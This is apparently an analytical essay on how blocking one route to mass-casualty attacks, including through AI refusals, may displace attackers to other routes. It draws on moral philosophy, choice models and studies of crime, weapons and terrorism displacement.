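Heavy tails also make the threshold measure unstable. Expected attacks above 50 deaths fell to zero in the example only because every successful substitute killed exactly 20 people. If deaths instead follow a power law with a mean of 20 and α of 2.4, which is a rough assumption but closer to how conventional attacks behave, expected deaths stay the same, but about 5% of successful substitutes kill more than 50 people. Four successes then produce about 0.19 expected attacks above 50 deaths, compared with 0.1 from the blocked route, so the safeguard appears to nearly double the number of catastrophes.

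Here the measure misleads because it counts all attacks above the threshold equally, whether they kill 60 people or 100,000. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths works better in this example. The expected number of catastrophes then falls from 0.1 to about 0.003, or by 97%, which is close to the reduction in deaths.

### Extra weight for extinction

Some critics of counting deaths think it gives too little weight to the worst outcomes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the gap between the two wars was very much greater than the gap between peace and the first war, because extinction also prevents all the lives that might have followed. He thought most people would see the gap between peace and the first war as the larger one.

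Philosophers with "person-affecting" views reply that people who never exist have not lost anything. On this view, extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but the missing generations don't make it worse. Another worry about Parfit's position is practical. If extinction has an enormous weight, the slightest chance of it can outweigh everything else, and an analyst could defend almost any safeguard regardless of how many ordinary attacks it caused.

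The disagreement over counting future generations affects fewer decisions about diversion than one might expect. Suppose the safeguard causes 75 more expected deaths than it prevents. If, in addition to the deaths already counted, about one successful attack in 5,300 on the blocked route would kill all 8 billion people alive, the safeguard breaks even without counting future generations. Counting them changes the result only if the chance that a successful attack causes extinction is lower than that. Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance, so in practice the disagreement may be as much about how likely extinction is as about how much future lives matter.

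### Adding up small harms

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped by fallen equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the technician should be rescued immediately, however many people are watching, because his suffering is far worse than any single viewer's loss.

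This matters for diversion when the substitute is a lesser *kind* of harm. Suppose a would-be mass killer turns to fraud and takes $500 each from a million people. If an analyst converts deaths into money and adds everything up, enough fraud will eventually outweigh a death. Someone who agrees with Scanlon would reject that conclusion at any number of victims, and would count nearly every switch from killing to petty fraud as a gain. The usual reply is that societies trade lives against small conveniences all the time, for example when they set speed limits, and could hardly function otherwise. (Some of the million victims will also be poor enough for $500 to be a serious loss.)

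When both routes kill, Scanlon's example gives no reason to stop adding up the harms, because each victim loses the same thing. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that even then the choice shouldn't depend on the numbers, and that someone who could save either one stranger or five might fairly toss a coin. Few philosophers have agreed with him. On his view, a health ministry would have no reason to prefer a vaccine that saved a thousand people to one that saved ten.

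### Moving harm onto other people

Even people who accept adding up deaths may object that a safeguard benefits some people and harms others. The British government debated a version of this objection in 1944. David Edmonds recounts in *Would You Kill the Fat Man?* (2013) that intelligence officers wanted to feed the Germans false reports through double agents, so that flying bombs aimed at London would fall short of the crowded centre and land in the southern suburbs. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected to the government deciding who should be hit.

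Morrison's objection has less force against an AI developer than against authorities who deliberately steer attackers, for instance by leaving one kind of target unguarded. When a developer's model refuses to help with a biological weapon, the attacker, not the developer, picks the next target. Nobody is entitled to have a company assist one mass murder to keep the murderer from attempting another.

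The strength of the new victims' complaint also depends on the risk they faced before. In a country of 100 million people where the ten biological attempts endanger everyone equally, 10,000 expected deaths give each person a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the substitute attacks fall at random on a million people who use one city centre, their risk is 80 in a million, or 1 in 12,500, so even they are slightly safer with the safeguard. But if the attackers all target a religious minority of 100,000, its members' risk rises to 1 in 1,250, eight times what it was. A group that bears all of the displaced attacks is worse off if it has fewer than 800,000 members.

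Attackers do often single out minorities, so this is a real drawback, and a 99.2% fall in the total does not justify it to the people affected. They could reasonably ask for something in return, such as guards at places of worship. They would have to ask the government, because an AI developer is in no position to provide guards.

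## How attackers choose a substitute

Nobody can observe most of the decisions attackers make after their preferred route is blocked. But they have usually already compared that route with some of the others, and their original choice reveals something about how they rank the options.

### The second-best argument

Suppose an attacker could carry out either of two plans and picks the first. If a safeguard makes that plan impossible and he turns to the second, he is left with a plan he had already rejected, so by his own standards he is worse off or, at best, equally well off. This second-best argument holds even if his aims make no sense to anyone else, as long as he knew about the second plan, could have chosen it, and picked the plan he valued more.

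It is tempting to conclude that the public must be better off, but his loss is the public's gain only if he values what the public fears. Let V be the value he places on a plan, and H the expected deaths from everything he would do under it, including repeated attempts. His choice shows that

V₁ ≥ V₂.

If an attacker cares only about how many people he kills, and judges his chances correctly, V equals H. Since he preferred the first plan to the substitute, H₂ can't exceed H₁, so d·m·r can't exceed 1 and diversion can't be malign. But if he wants money or fame, his choice doesn't show which plan would kill more people.

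Suppose an extortionist expects to make $1 million by attacking a payment company's computers and $900,000 by attacking a hospital's. The company improves its defences, so he attacks the hospital instead. He expects to make $100,000 less, but patients may die.

Some formal models rule this case out by assumption. In *In the Opponent's Shoes*, a review of models of terrorists' decisions, Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller point out that several models, especially those based on game theory, treat the two sides' objectives as "diametrically opposed", so any loss to the attacker is a gain to the defender. They note that in reality each side may have objectives that the other doesn't consider.

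The argument can also fail for an attacker who wants only to maximise expected deaths, because he may misjudge his chances. In the earlier example, an attempt on the mass-casualty route has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success and causes 0.5 expected deaths, while the conventional substitute causes 8. He would choose the mass-casualty route only if he thought its chance of success was at least 16 times its true value. Blocking that route would then raise expected deaths from 0.5 to 8 by moving him to the conventional attack. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller found no direct evidence on how accurately terrorists estimate their chances, but they infer from research on other people that terrorists probably overestimate them.

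The attacker might also choose the near-hopeless route knowing the odds, because he likes long shots. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggest that analysts should, as a precaution, assume terrorists are risk-seeking, because anger tends to make people more willing to take risks. If a man's satisfaction rises with the square of the death toll, a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing 100,000 people is worth 50,000 to him, and a 40% chance of killing 20 is worth only 160. He would take the first gamble even though its expected death toll is a sixteenth of the second's.

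### Switching to something worse

Even an attacker who wants deaths and judges the odds correctly will usually care about effort, money and the risk of arrest as well. Let C be these costs, measured by the number of expected deaths he would forgo to avoid them. He now chooses the plan with the highest H − C, so his original choice shows that

H₂ − H₁ ≤ C₂ − C₁.

An attacker's substitute can be deadlier than his first plan if it is also hard enough that he preferred the first. Suppose he scores each plan by its expected deaths minus its difficulty. An easy plan with 8 expected deaths and a difficulty of 2 scores 6, while a harder plan with 12 expected deaths and a difficulty of 7 scores 5, so he prefers the easy plan. If the authorities block only the easy plan, he switches to the harder one and expected deaths rise by half.

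Andresen describes offenders as taking the easiest and most attractive targets first, then less attractive and more difficult ones, until the payoff no longer justifies the risk. Each new target appeals less to the offender than the last, but the crime may do more harm to its victims. A car thief who takes up armed robbery, for example, may have always known that robbery paid better but avoided it because it was more dangerous.

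Attackers are therefore most likely to switch to a more severe route when a block closes an easy, low-severity one. A safeguard against mass-casualty weapons closes a route already near the top of the severity scale, which leaves fewer worse routes. But an attacker who can no longer pursue a weapon that could kill thousands might still turn to one that could kill millions, if difficulty was all that had deterred him from it.

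### What different attackers would accept

An attacker who wants mass death loses the most from a block and achieves nothing he wants by giving up. He has the strongest reason to look for a way round it, so an analyst should assume a high displaced share for this group. His natural second choice is another mass-casualty route, which could leave the harm ratio close to 1. If he doesn't think he can manage one, he may settle for a conventional attack that kills far fewer people. The retained benefit then depends mostly on whether he can find a second mass-casualty route.

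Political attackers are harder to predict because they want several things from violence. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller group these into revenge, renown and reaction, where reaction means getting an opponent to do something, such as change a policy or give up territory. They point to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people but disrupted mail across the United States, spread panic and cost about $1 billion. Someone who wants fear and publicity may be nearly as satisfied with an attack like that as with one that kills thousands, and if he switched, far fewer people would die. But an attacker who cares little about the death toll could also switch from a spectacular attack that kills few people to a less spectacular one that kills many.

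An organisation may also care more about its own survival than its declared cause. The political scientist Max Abrahms, whose work Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller draw on, argues that terrorist groups behave as if they were trying to preserve the bonds between their members. They reject settlements that would give them much of what they demand, and sometimes attack anonymously to avoid reprisals, even though doing so can't force concessions. Such a group would accept a substitute that kept its members together and attracted recruits. It might even abandon a mass-casualty plan that nobody had blocked, for fear of retaliation.

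The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects offenders who want money to look for other crimes with similar returns. They won't necessarily continue until they have replaced all their lost income. The Center's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* argues that bank robbers, like everyone else, sometimes have to live on less. A man who wanted a biological weapon to demand a ransom might turn to fraud, which would kill nobody. He might equally attack hospital computers, which could kill patients, because he chooses by profit and risk and his only reason to avoid deaths is the attention they bring.

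Real attackers mix these motives, and the mixture can change. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller criticise models that treat terrorists' preferences as fixed, since a new leader or a recent action by the other side can alter them. An attacker whose first choice is blocked may therefore pick a different substitute a year later than he would have picked that day.

### What limits switching

Two routes can serve the same motive and still be poor substitutes. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. For theft, these include how much the thief is likely to get, the skill and planning required, the risk of arrest, and whether the thief must confront the victim. Offenders differ in which properties they care about. Picking pockets and robbing banks both yield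 cash, but a pickpocket who relies on never being noticed is unlikely to take up bank robbery.

Biological and vehicle attacks both kill strangers but otherwise have little in common. A biological attack takes long preparation and technical skill, but it might let the attacker stay away from his victims and escape. A vehicle attack takes almost no skill, puts him face to face with his victims, and usually ends in his death or arrest. An attacker who mainly wants to kill may accept a vehicle attack as a substitute, but one who was attracted by the distance and the chance of escape may not.

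Attackers' skills also narrow the choice. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, most offenders learn their methods from associates and from experience, and displacement is much less likely when no other available target suits the skills they have. Highly motivated offenders may learn new skills, but that takes time, and there is less crime while they do. Materials can also limit switching, because specialised equipment, unlike savings, may be useless for another route.

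An attacker who has failed to make a biological weapon can still drive a lorry into a crowd, which takes little skill, but he may well lack the skill to switch to another difficult mass-casualty route.

Specialisation can discourage organisations, as well as individuals, from switching methods. The Soviet biological weapons programme seems to have employed many scientists who each worked on a single microbe. If an opponent developed a vaccine against one of these microbes, its specialists would have had more reason to look for a way round the vaccine than to start again with another disease. Internal politics could have the same effect, since an established team will defend its budget even when its project no longer makes sense.

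Offenders also prefer familiar alternatives, so the Center advises police to identify the easiest changes in advance and either block or watch for them. A developer of AI safeguards could do the same, starting with the routes closest to the one it has blocked.

Some attackers give up when the risks get too high. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite evidence that terrorists adopt riskier tactics only when those tactics are also more effective, but they describe some suicide attackers as carrying on to their deaths instead of reconsidering their beliefs as the toll on them rises. Criminologists are more optimistic about "expressive" offenders, who act from emotion and are less likely to switch once the situation that provoked them has changed. That probably doesn't apply to a man who has held a grievance for years, because blocking his weapon doesn't remove the grievance.

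### A model of the choice

Analysts who want numbers for these decisions can borrow from transport planning, where forecasters have long had to predict what commuters will do when a service closes. A standard tool is the multinomial logit model. It gives each option i a value Vᵢ that is common to everyone, and adds a random term for whatever the forecaster can't observe about each person. With certain assumptions about that random term, *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the probability of choosing option i as

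Pr(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the available options, including option i. An option with a higher value is more likely to be chosen, but the others keep some chance.

This formula is useful because the ratio between the probabilities of any two options doesn't depend on what else is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If one option disappears, the people who would have chosen it switch to the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares.

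Suppose that, of 900 people who might carry out an attack, 10% choose the mass-casualty route that a safeguard is about to block, 30% choose a conventional attack, 20% choose a different mass-casualty route, and 40% decide not to attack. These shares are invented.

| Option | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked mass-casualty route | 90 | 0 | −90 |
| Conventional attack | 270 | 300 | +30 |
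| Other mass-casualty route | 180 | 200 | +20 |
| No attack | 360 | 400 | +40 |

Of the 90 people who lose their first choice, one third move to the conventional attack, two ninths to the other mass-casualty route, and four ninths give up. The displaced share is therefore five ninths, or about 56%. The general formula is

d = (combined share of the other attack routes) / (1 − share of the blocked route),

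which here is 0.5 / 0.9.

Suppose each displaced attacker makes one new attempt. Suppose also that the conventional attack has a harm ratio of 0.008, as in the earlier example, and that the other mass-casualty route is as dangerous as the blocked one, with a harm ratio of 1. The retained benefit is then 1 − (1/3 × 0.008 + 2/9 × 1), or about 78%. Nearly all of the lost benefit comes from the 20 people who find the other mass-casualty route.

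The displaced share in this model depends heavily on whom the analyst counts as a potential attacker. Adding 9,000 people who would never attack anyone increases the "no attack" group from 360 to 9,360 and lowers the displaced share from 56% to less than 5%, without changing anything about the 90 attackers. The model treats these attackers as no more determined than anyone else in the population, although they had already decided on mass murder. The formula therefore probably understates their displaced share, unless the analyst counts only people who are about equally determined.

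### When two routes are close substitutes

Proportional switching also gives the wrong answer when two of the options are nearly the same. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example. Commuters choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, and half choose each. If the bus company then offers both red and blue buses, identical except for colour, the logit model treats them as separate options, and the car's predicted share falls from a half to a third. In reality, few drivers would switch because of a new bus colour.

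The error works in reverse when an option disappears. Suppose half of commuters drive, a quarter take red buses and a quarter take blue ones. If the red buses stop running, the logit model predicts that two thirds of their passengers will start driving, although nearly all of them would take a blue bus.

For an attacker who wants as many deaths as possible, two mass-casualty routes may be close substitutes, like the two buses. If so, assuming proportional switching overestimates how many attackers would turn to conventional attacks or give up, and underestimates how many would turn to the other mass-casualty route. The assumption therefore overstates the safeguard's benefit.

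*Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* explains the usual correction, which is to group similar options into a "nest". The analyst can picture the choice in two stages, first between the nest and everything outside it, then between the options within the nest. A parameter θ, between 0 and 1, sets how dissimilar the options in the nest are. At 1, they are no more alike than any other two options, and the model reduces to the ordinary logit. As θ approaches 0, they become almost perfect substitutes.

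The value of a nest to the person choosing is

θ × ln(Σ exp(Vᵢ / θ)),

where the sum covers only the options inside it. In the example, the two mass-casualty routes together have a 30% share, of which the blocked route has one third and the other route two thirds. Removing the blocked route reduces the nest's weight from 0.3 to

0.3 × (2/3)^θ.

The options outside the nest keep their combined weight of 0.7. Dividing each option's weight by the new total gives its new share. For the 90 people who lose their first choice, the results are:

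| θ | Other mass-casualty route | Conventional attack | No attack | Displaced share | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 53 | 16 | 21 | 77% | 41% |
| close to 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The original shares and harm ratios are the same in every row. Changing only the assumption about how similar two routes seem to attackers reduces the retained benefit from 78% to nothing.

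If the safeguard instead covers both mass-casualty routes, all 270 people in the nest split between a conventional attack and no attack in the ratio 3 to 4. The displaced share is therefore three sevenths, and the retained benefit is 99.7%. With θ at 0.5, blocking both routes prevents more than seven times as much expected harm as blocking one, although it stops only three times as many attempts.

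Choosing the nests takes some judgement. Four options allow thirteen possible two-level arrangements, according to *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model*. Transport planners have surveys of thousands of commuters and use statistical tests to help choose between arrangements, but there have been too few mass-casualty attackers to estimate θ or even the basic shares. An analyst could reasonably group routes by severity, by the skills they require, or by whether the attacker expects to survive. It is sensible to try several groupings and values of θ and check whether the case for the safeguard holds under all of them.

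### Substitution in biosecurity

Biodefence specialists have long faced these problems. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, warned in his memoir *Biohazard* that an enemy who knows which disease troops have been vaccinated against can use another. Similarly, Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) argue in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* that vaccinating a population against smallpox might raise the chance of an anthrax attack, and that strong border controls might lead terrorists to attack a different country.

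An attacker may respond to a countermeasure by switching to another disease, though he has other options. The replacement should be less severe if he picked the first disease because he thought it would do the most damage, but it could be more severe if he picked the first because it was easy to obtain or handle.

Instead of switching, an attacker may escalate by modifying the original agent so that the countermeasure no longer works. Severity then tends to rise, because the countermeasure's protection is lost and the modified agent may be more dangerous than the natural one. The extra work reduces the attacker's chance of success, though, so expected harm may still fall. A programme with many specialists is more likely to escalate than to switch.

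A countermeasure can also create a threat by drawing attention to it, which is known as an attention hazard. Suppose a government starts looking for a treatment for a disease that its adversary has never considered as a weapon. The adversary notices and starts trying to weaponize the disease. If making the weapon is easier than finding the treatment, severity goes up, at least until the treatment is ready. A terrorist group would probably use the weapon as soon as it had one, but a state might store it for years, in which case a late treatment would still be worth having. Even a successful search can do harm, because the adversary is now working on that disease and may escalate.

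The most troubling case is research that reveals which attack nobody can counter. Suppose defenders could quickly find a countermeasure to nine of ten possible attacks in an emergency, but the tenth is impossible to counter, and nobody knows in advance which one it is. An attacker choosing at random has a 10% chance of picking it. If defenders research all ten and publish the results, the attacker can pick it every time. If we assume, for illustration, that the attack without a countermeasure kills 10,000 people and each of the others kills 500, expected deaths per attack rise from 1,450 to 10,000.

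That calculation assumes that the adversary learns the results and can carry out the remaining attack. Defenders might keep the findings secret, or use them to restrict access to whatever the attack requires. But the example shows that solving nine tenths of a problem can make it worse if the solutions steer attackers towards the remaining tenth.

Severity goes down when a countermeasure makes the whole programme less attractive. An adversary developing two weapons may lose interest in both once there is a cure for one, because the other doesn't justify the programme's cost. Better ways to trace an attack to its source could have this effect, since they make biological weapons less useful for assassination and sabotage. They would do less to discourage a state that wants the weapons as a deterrent, because it wants its enemies to know who would retaliate. Weapons held for deterrence may also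 be the ones most capable of causing a global catastrophe.

All of this favours broad countermeasures over narrow ones. A vaccine against one disease leaves the attacker free to choose another, whereas protective masks, air filtration and sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens work against many diseases. In the nested model, a broad countermeasure acts on the whole nest, so attackers have to move to a different type of attack or give up. It also makes the programme less appealing, and defenders who use it reveal less about which disease they fear than they would with a narrow one. For the same reasons, defenders should hesitate to start a race over a single agent unless they expect to win it.

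Keohane and Zeckhauser distinguish measures against a particular kind of attack from measures against a terrorist organisation's overall capacity, which is its accumulated money, weapons, expertise and recruits. Airport baggage checks make hijacking harder but leave the organisation with the same resources to use in other attacks, whereas cutting off its funds leaves it with less for every kind of attack. They also assume that expected losses grow faster than capacity. If that is right, reducing the capacity of a large organisation is especially valuable.

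Narrow countermeasures can still be worth having. A vaccine for a single disease may protect against it much better than masks or air filters would, and an attacker who can obtain only that pathogen cannot switch to another. The case for them is weakest against a state programme with many teams, because it can move money from one agent to another.

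## What crime, weapons and terrorism studies found

The share of a safeguard's benefit that remains after displacement depends on how many new attempts the blocked attackers make and how harmful those attempts are. Researchers have counted crimes and attacks before and after preventive measures for decades, which gives a rough idea of how many attempts were displaced. Few have compared the harm done by the new offences with the harm the prevented ones would have done.

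### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Evaluators often looked for more than one form of displacement, such as to nearby streets and to other hours, so the review had 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the scheme's reach, appeared in 27%.

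The 26% is the fraction of observations in which some crime seemed to move, whether that was nearly all of the blocked crime or a small part of it, so it does not estimate the displaced share, d. Only 13 of the studies had the data to compare the size of the displacement with the size of the reduction. Guerette and Bowers found that when displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction the scheme achieved, so d·m was usually below 1.

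According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a weak standard. Many evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer either way, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without supporting data. The Center therefore offers the percentages as a general guide to how likely each outcome is.

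Most evaluators checked whether crime had moved to the surrounding area, which is the easiest kind of displacement to see, and they found that it had in 23% of cases. Only 5% of the observations concerned a shift to other times and 14% a shift to other targets, but evaluators found displacement more often in those observations (36% and 33%), possibly because they checked mainly where they already suspected it. Few researchers have closely studied changes in the type of crime, which most resemble a change of route. The review therefore gives some idea of how often crime moves, but very little evidence on whether the new crimes are less serious.

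Interviews with offenders can give more direct evidence about d. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The figure covers only a short period, though, and burglars who give up for the day may well try again the next.

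Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* gives two explanations for diffusion, deterrence (offenders think the risk of arrest has risen) and discouragement (they think crime has become more work). During police operations in Jersey City, researchers interviewed people involved in prostitution and drug dealing and found them reluctant to set up elsewhere, partly because other offenders controlled the alternative areas. Disorder fell in the neighbouring streets as well as in the targeted ones.

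Displacement seems to be uncommon beyond nearby streets too. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* reviews 43 quasi-experimental studies of measures covering areas larger than a crime hot spot, and finds that displacement was not common.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson introduced the standard measure of displacement to nearby places in 2003. An evaluator counts crimes in three areas, before and after the police act: the target area (A), a buffer around it where displaced crime would probably go (B), and a control area that shows the general trend (C). With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the weighted displacement quotient is

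WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

The denominator measures how much crime changed in the target area, and the numerator measures how much it changed in the buffer, both relative to the control area. Suppose that crimes in the target area fall from 200 to 150, crimes in the buffer rise from 100 to 110, and the control area has 1,000 in both periods. The quotient is 0.01 / −0.05, or −0.2, which means that, in effect, 10 of the 50 crimes prevented in the target area moved to the buffer.

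A negative quotient therefore means displacement and a positive one means diffusion. If the buffer catches everything that moved, the quotient is simply −d·m, and the retained benefit becomes

1 + WDQ × r.

Ratcliffe and Breen reproduce a table in which a quotient near −1 means the programme had no net benefit and a lower quotient means it was worse than doing nothing. These labels are right only if the new crimes are as harmful as the old ones (r = 1). If every blocked burglary turned into a shop theft a tenth as harmful, the quotient would be −1, but the programme would still keep 90% of its benefit.

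The choice of buffer can also change the result. A buffer that is too small misses crime that moved further away, and one that is too large includes so many unrelated crimes that they hide a real shift. Ratcliffe and Breen advise against a uniform ring, because offenders may not cross a river, a park or the edge of a gang's territory. In their case study of extra police patrols in hot spots in Camden, New Jersey, in 2005, crime fell markedly in the target area, and there were signs that the benefit spread into the surrounding buffer.

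No buffer would work for a mass-casualty plot, since the substitute attack could come anywhere.

### Property crime and violence in Bogotá

The consensus that displacement is rare rests mostly on small studies. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out that the median study of hot-spot policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect a small increase spread over many neighbouring streets. They think even the combined studies cannot rule out large harmful spillovers.

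Their own experiment covered 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, each running from one intersection to the next. The city randomly assigned segments to extra policing, extra municipal services such as lighting repairs and rubbish collection, both, or neither. For eight months, 756 segments received about 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the 92 minutes that comparison streets received. The researchers also tracked reported crime on 77,848 other segments within 250 metres.

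The researchers estimated that the two programmes directly prevented about 100 crimes, and that about 914 more crimes took place on nearby streets. Taken literally, these figures put d·m at about 9. That is hard to believe, since a thief who moves one street over has no obvious reason to steal nine times as often. The total comes mainly from multiplying an estimated 0.017 extra crimes per street by more than 52,000 streets near the extra patrols, so a small error in the per-street estimate produces a large error in the citywide total. When the researchers counted how many treated streets were nearby, instead of whether there were any, the estimated effect on neighbouring streets changed sign.

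Separating the crimes by type gives a more interesting result:

| Reported crimes | Estimated change citywide | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −159 to +43 |

The last row is included in the row above it. None of these changes is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between property and violent crime is significant at the 10% level (p = 0.071). Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief has a lasting motive, so the police only change where he steals, whereas a man who loses his temper may have calmed down by the time the patrol leaves.

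If the estimates are right, counting crimes gives the wrong answer about the policy. Total harm falls as long as the average violent crime does more than 5.6 times as much harm as the average property crime (990 divided by 177). Many people would accept that ratio, since the violent category includes homicides and sexual assaults. But the estimates may well be wrong. The fall in violent crime on the patrolled streets was no longer statistically significant when the researchers modelled spillovers in other ways. The abstract of the journal version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), no longer mentions a fall in homicide and rape, and reports that the results rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

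In the experiment, some thieves probably moved elsewhere and some fights never happened, but it does not show anyone replacing violence with theft. It is relevant to mass-casualty attacks because it suggests a difference between planned and impulsive offences. Someone who spends months on a biological weapon resembles the thieves in having a motive that will outlast an AI's refusal.

### From guns to knives

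Criminologists who study weapons have paid more attention to severity. Opponents of gun control in the 1960s argued that someone who wants to kill will find another weapon if he has no gun. Zimring's *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* tested that argument with Chicago police records of homicides and serious non-fatal assaults from 1965 to 1967.

Harding recounts Zimring's finding that, for every 100 attacks reported to the police, guns produced about five times as many homicides as knives, the next most dangerous weapon. If every gun attacker switched to a knife and attacked once, d and m would both be 1 and r would be about 0.2. The number of assaults would stay the same, but deaths from them would fall by about 80%. *Firearms Homicides and Gun Control Effectiveness* also infers from Zimring's work that homicides would probably fall even if attackers turned to less dangerous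 weapons.

The value of r would be well above 0.2 if people who intended to kill chose guns and those who picked up a knife wanted only to hurt or frighten someone, because a determined killer with a knife would then be much more dangerous than the average knife attacker. Zimring looked for signs of intent in the attacks, including whether the attacker had used the weapon once or several times. He concluded that roughly equal proportions of gun and knife attacks were of a kind likely to lead to "ambiguously motivated homicide", in which it is unclear whether the attacker had settled on killing. Whether the victim of such an attack lives depends a good deal on the weapon.

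National figures also suggest that guns make violent crime deadlier, though they control less for who chose which weapon. *Firearms and Violence* reports that guns were involved in 28% of serious violent crimes in the United States and 71.5% of homicides. These figures imply that violent crimes with a gun ended in homicide about six times as often as those without one. This ratio is cruder than Zimring's because it combines robberies, rapes and assaults.

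Zimring's comparison is still the clearest evidence in any of these fields that harm can fall a lot even if every attacker switches to another weapon. But he compared two groups of attackers and did not observe anyone switching. The reduction also depends on attackers being ambivalent about killing. A man determined to kill a particular person can keep stabbing or come back the next day, and if he makes five attempts instead of one, the reduction disappears. Would-be mass killers are presumably much more like him than like someone who stabs once in a quarrel and stops.

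### From handguns to rifles and shotguns

Zimring assumes that offenders who can't get a gun will use a knife instead. The criminologist Gary Kleck is known for replying that a ban on handguns alone might push offenders to rifles and shotguns, which are deadlier. GunCite, a website that opposes gun control, carries a version of this argument by the lawyer Don Kates. He says that a handgun wound is 1.3 to 3 times as lethal as a knife wound, but that a rifle or shotgun wound is 5 to 11.4 times as lethal as a handgun wound. He also cites a survey of about 2,000 imprisoned felons, in which well over 80% of those who had often misused handguns said they would use a rifle or shotgun if they couldn't get a handgun.

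Those ratios are enough to work out a break-even point. Let s be the share of handgun attackers who switch to long guns, and suppose that all the others use knives. If L is the lethality of a long gun relative to a handgun, and k the lethality of a knife relative to a handgun, deaths stay the same when

s × L + (1 − s) × k = 1,

which gives

s = (1 − k) / (L − k).

The ban stops saving lives once about 14% of attackers choose long guns, using the figures least favourable to Kates's case (L = 5 and k = 1/3), or about 2%, using the most favourable (L = 11.4 and k = 1/1.3). If 30% switched to long guns, deaths would rise by at least 73%.

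Even if half of the attackers stopped attacking people altogether, the break-even share under the first pair of ratios would rise only from 14% to 18%, because knives accounted for few of the deaths to begin with. The result depends mainly on how many attackers switch to the one alternative that is worse than the weapon they lost.

However, there are good reasons to doubt the inputs. The ratios are per wound rather than per attack, so they leave out how often an attacker hits anyone. The objection to Zimring's figures also applies, since people who bring a rifle to an attack may be more intent on killing than people who carry a pistol every day. A long gun is hard to hide, so it is a poor substitute for a handgun that someone carries out of habit and uses in an argument. What frequent offenders in prison say about a hypothetical ban is weak evidence of what other gun owners would do.

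Both sides agree that the outcome depends on how lethal the substitute weapon is. They disagree about which weapon attackers would choose, and they are partly discussing different policies, since a ban on all guns would not leave long guns available. Kates's argument illustrates how displacement can become malign when a ban covers the less dangerous of two similar options.

A safeguard against a mass-casualty route is less likely to push attackers toward something worse, because few alternatives are worse. If handguns are blocked and long guns are five times as deadly, only a fifth of the attackers need to switch to long guns to restore all of the harm. If the substitute were only as harmful as the blocked route, every attacker would have to switch, assuming one new attempt each.

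### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, after a wave of hijackings, and economists have studied the results ever since. William Landes published the earliest evaluation in 1978. He used American aviation records from 1961 to 1976 to study how the risk of capture, prison or death affected the number of hijackings per quarter and the time between them. He measured only hijackings, so his study could not show whether would-be hijackers took up something else.

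*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages increased. It found that some kinds of attack were substitutes, with one rising as another fell, while others were complements that rose and fell together. The fall in diplomatic incidents looks much like what criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

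Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, brought this research together in a systematic review. They searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that met their standard for moderately rigorous methods. For airport security, their averages were:

| Outcome | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
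|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other terrorist events | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All findings combined | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The period was usually three months. Dividing 6.8 by 6.3 doesn't give d·m, because the 6.8 is an average over separate findings, each for a different outcome, such as bombings, hostage-taking or events in which someone died. If several kinds of attack each rose by that much, the total increase was larger than 6.8, but some of the outcomes overlap, so adding them up would count some attacks more than once. The combined figure of −1.0 is likewise the average of a mixed set of findings, not the change in the total number of attacks.

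Lum and colleagues describe their use of these statistical methods as exploratory. Several of the findings come from the same researchers working on similar data, so they do not confirm one another as independent studies would. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates airport screening "promising" because it reduced hijackings, though it also reports the rise in other attacks. It adds that four of the five studies used data from 1988 or earlier and may not apply to airports today.

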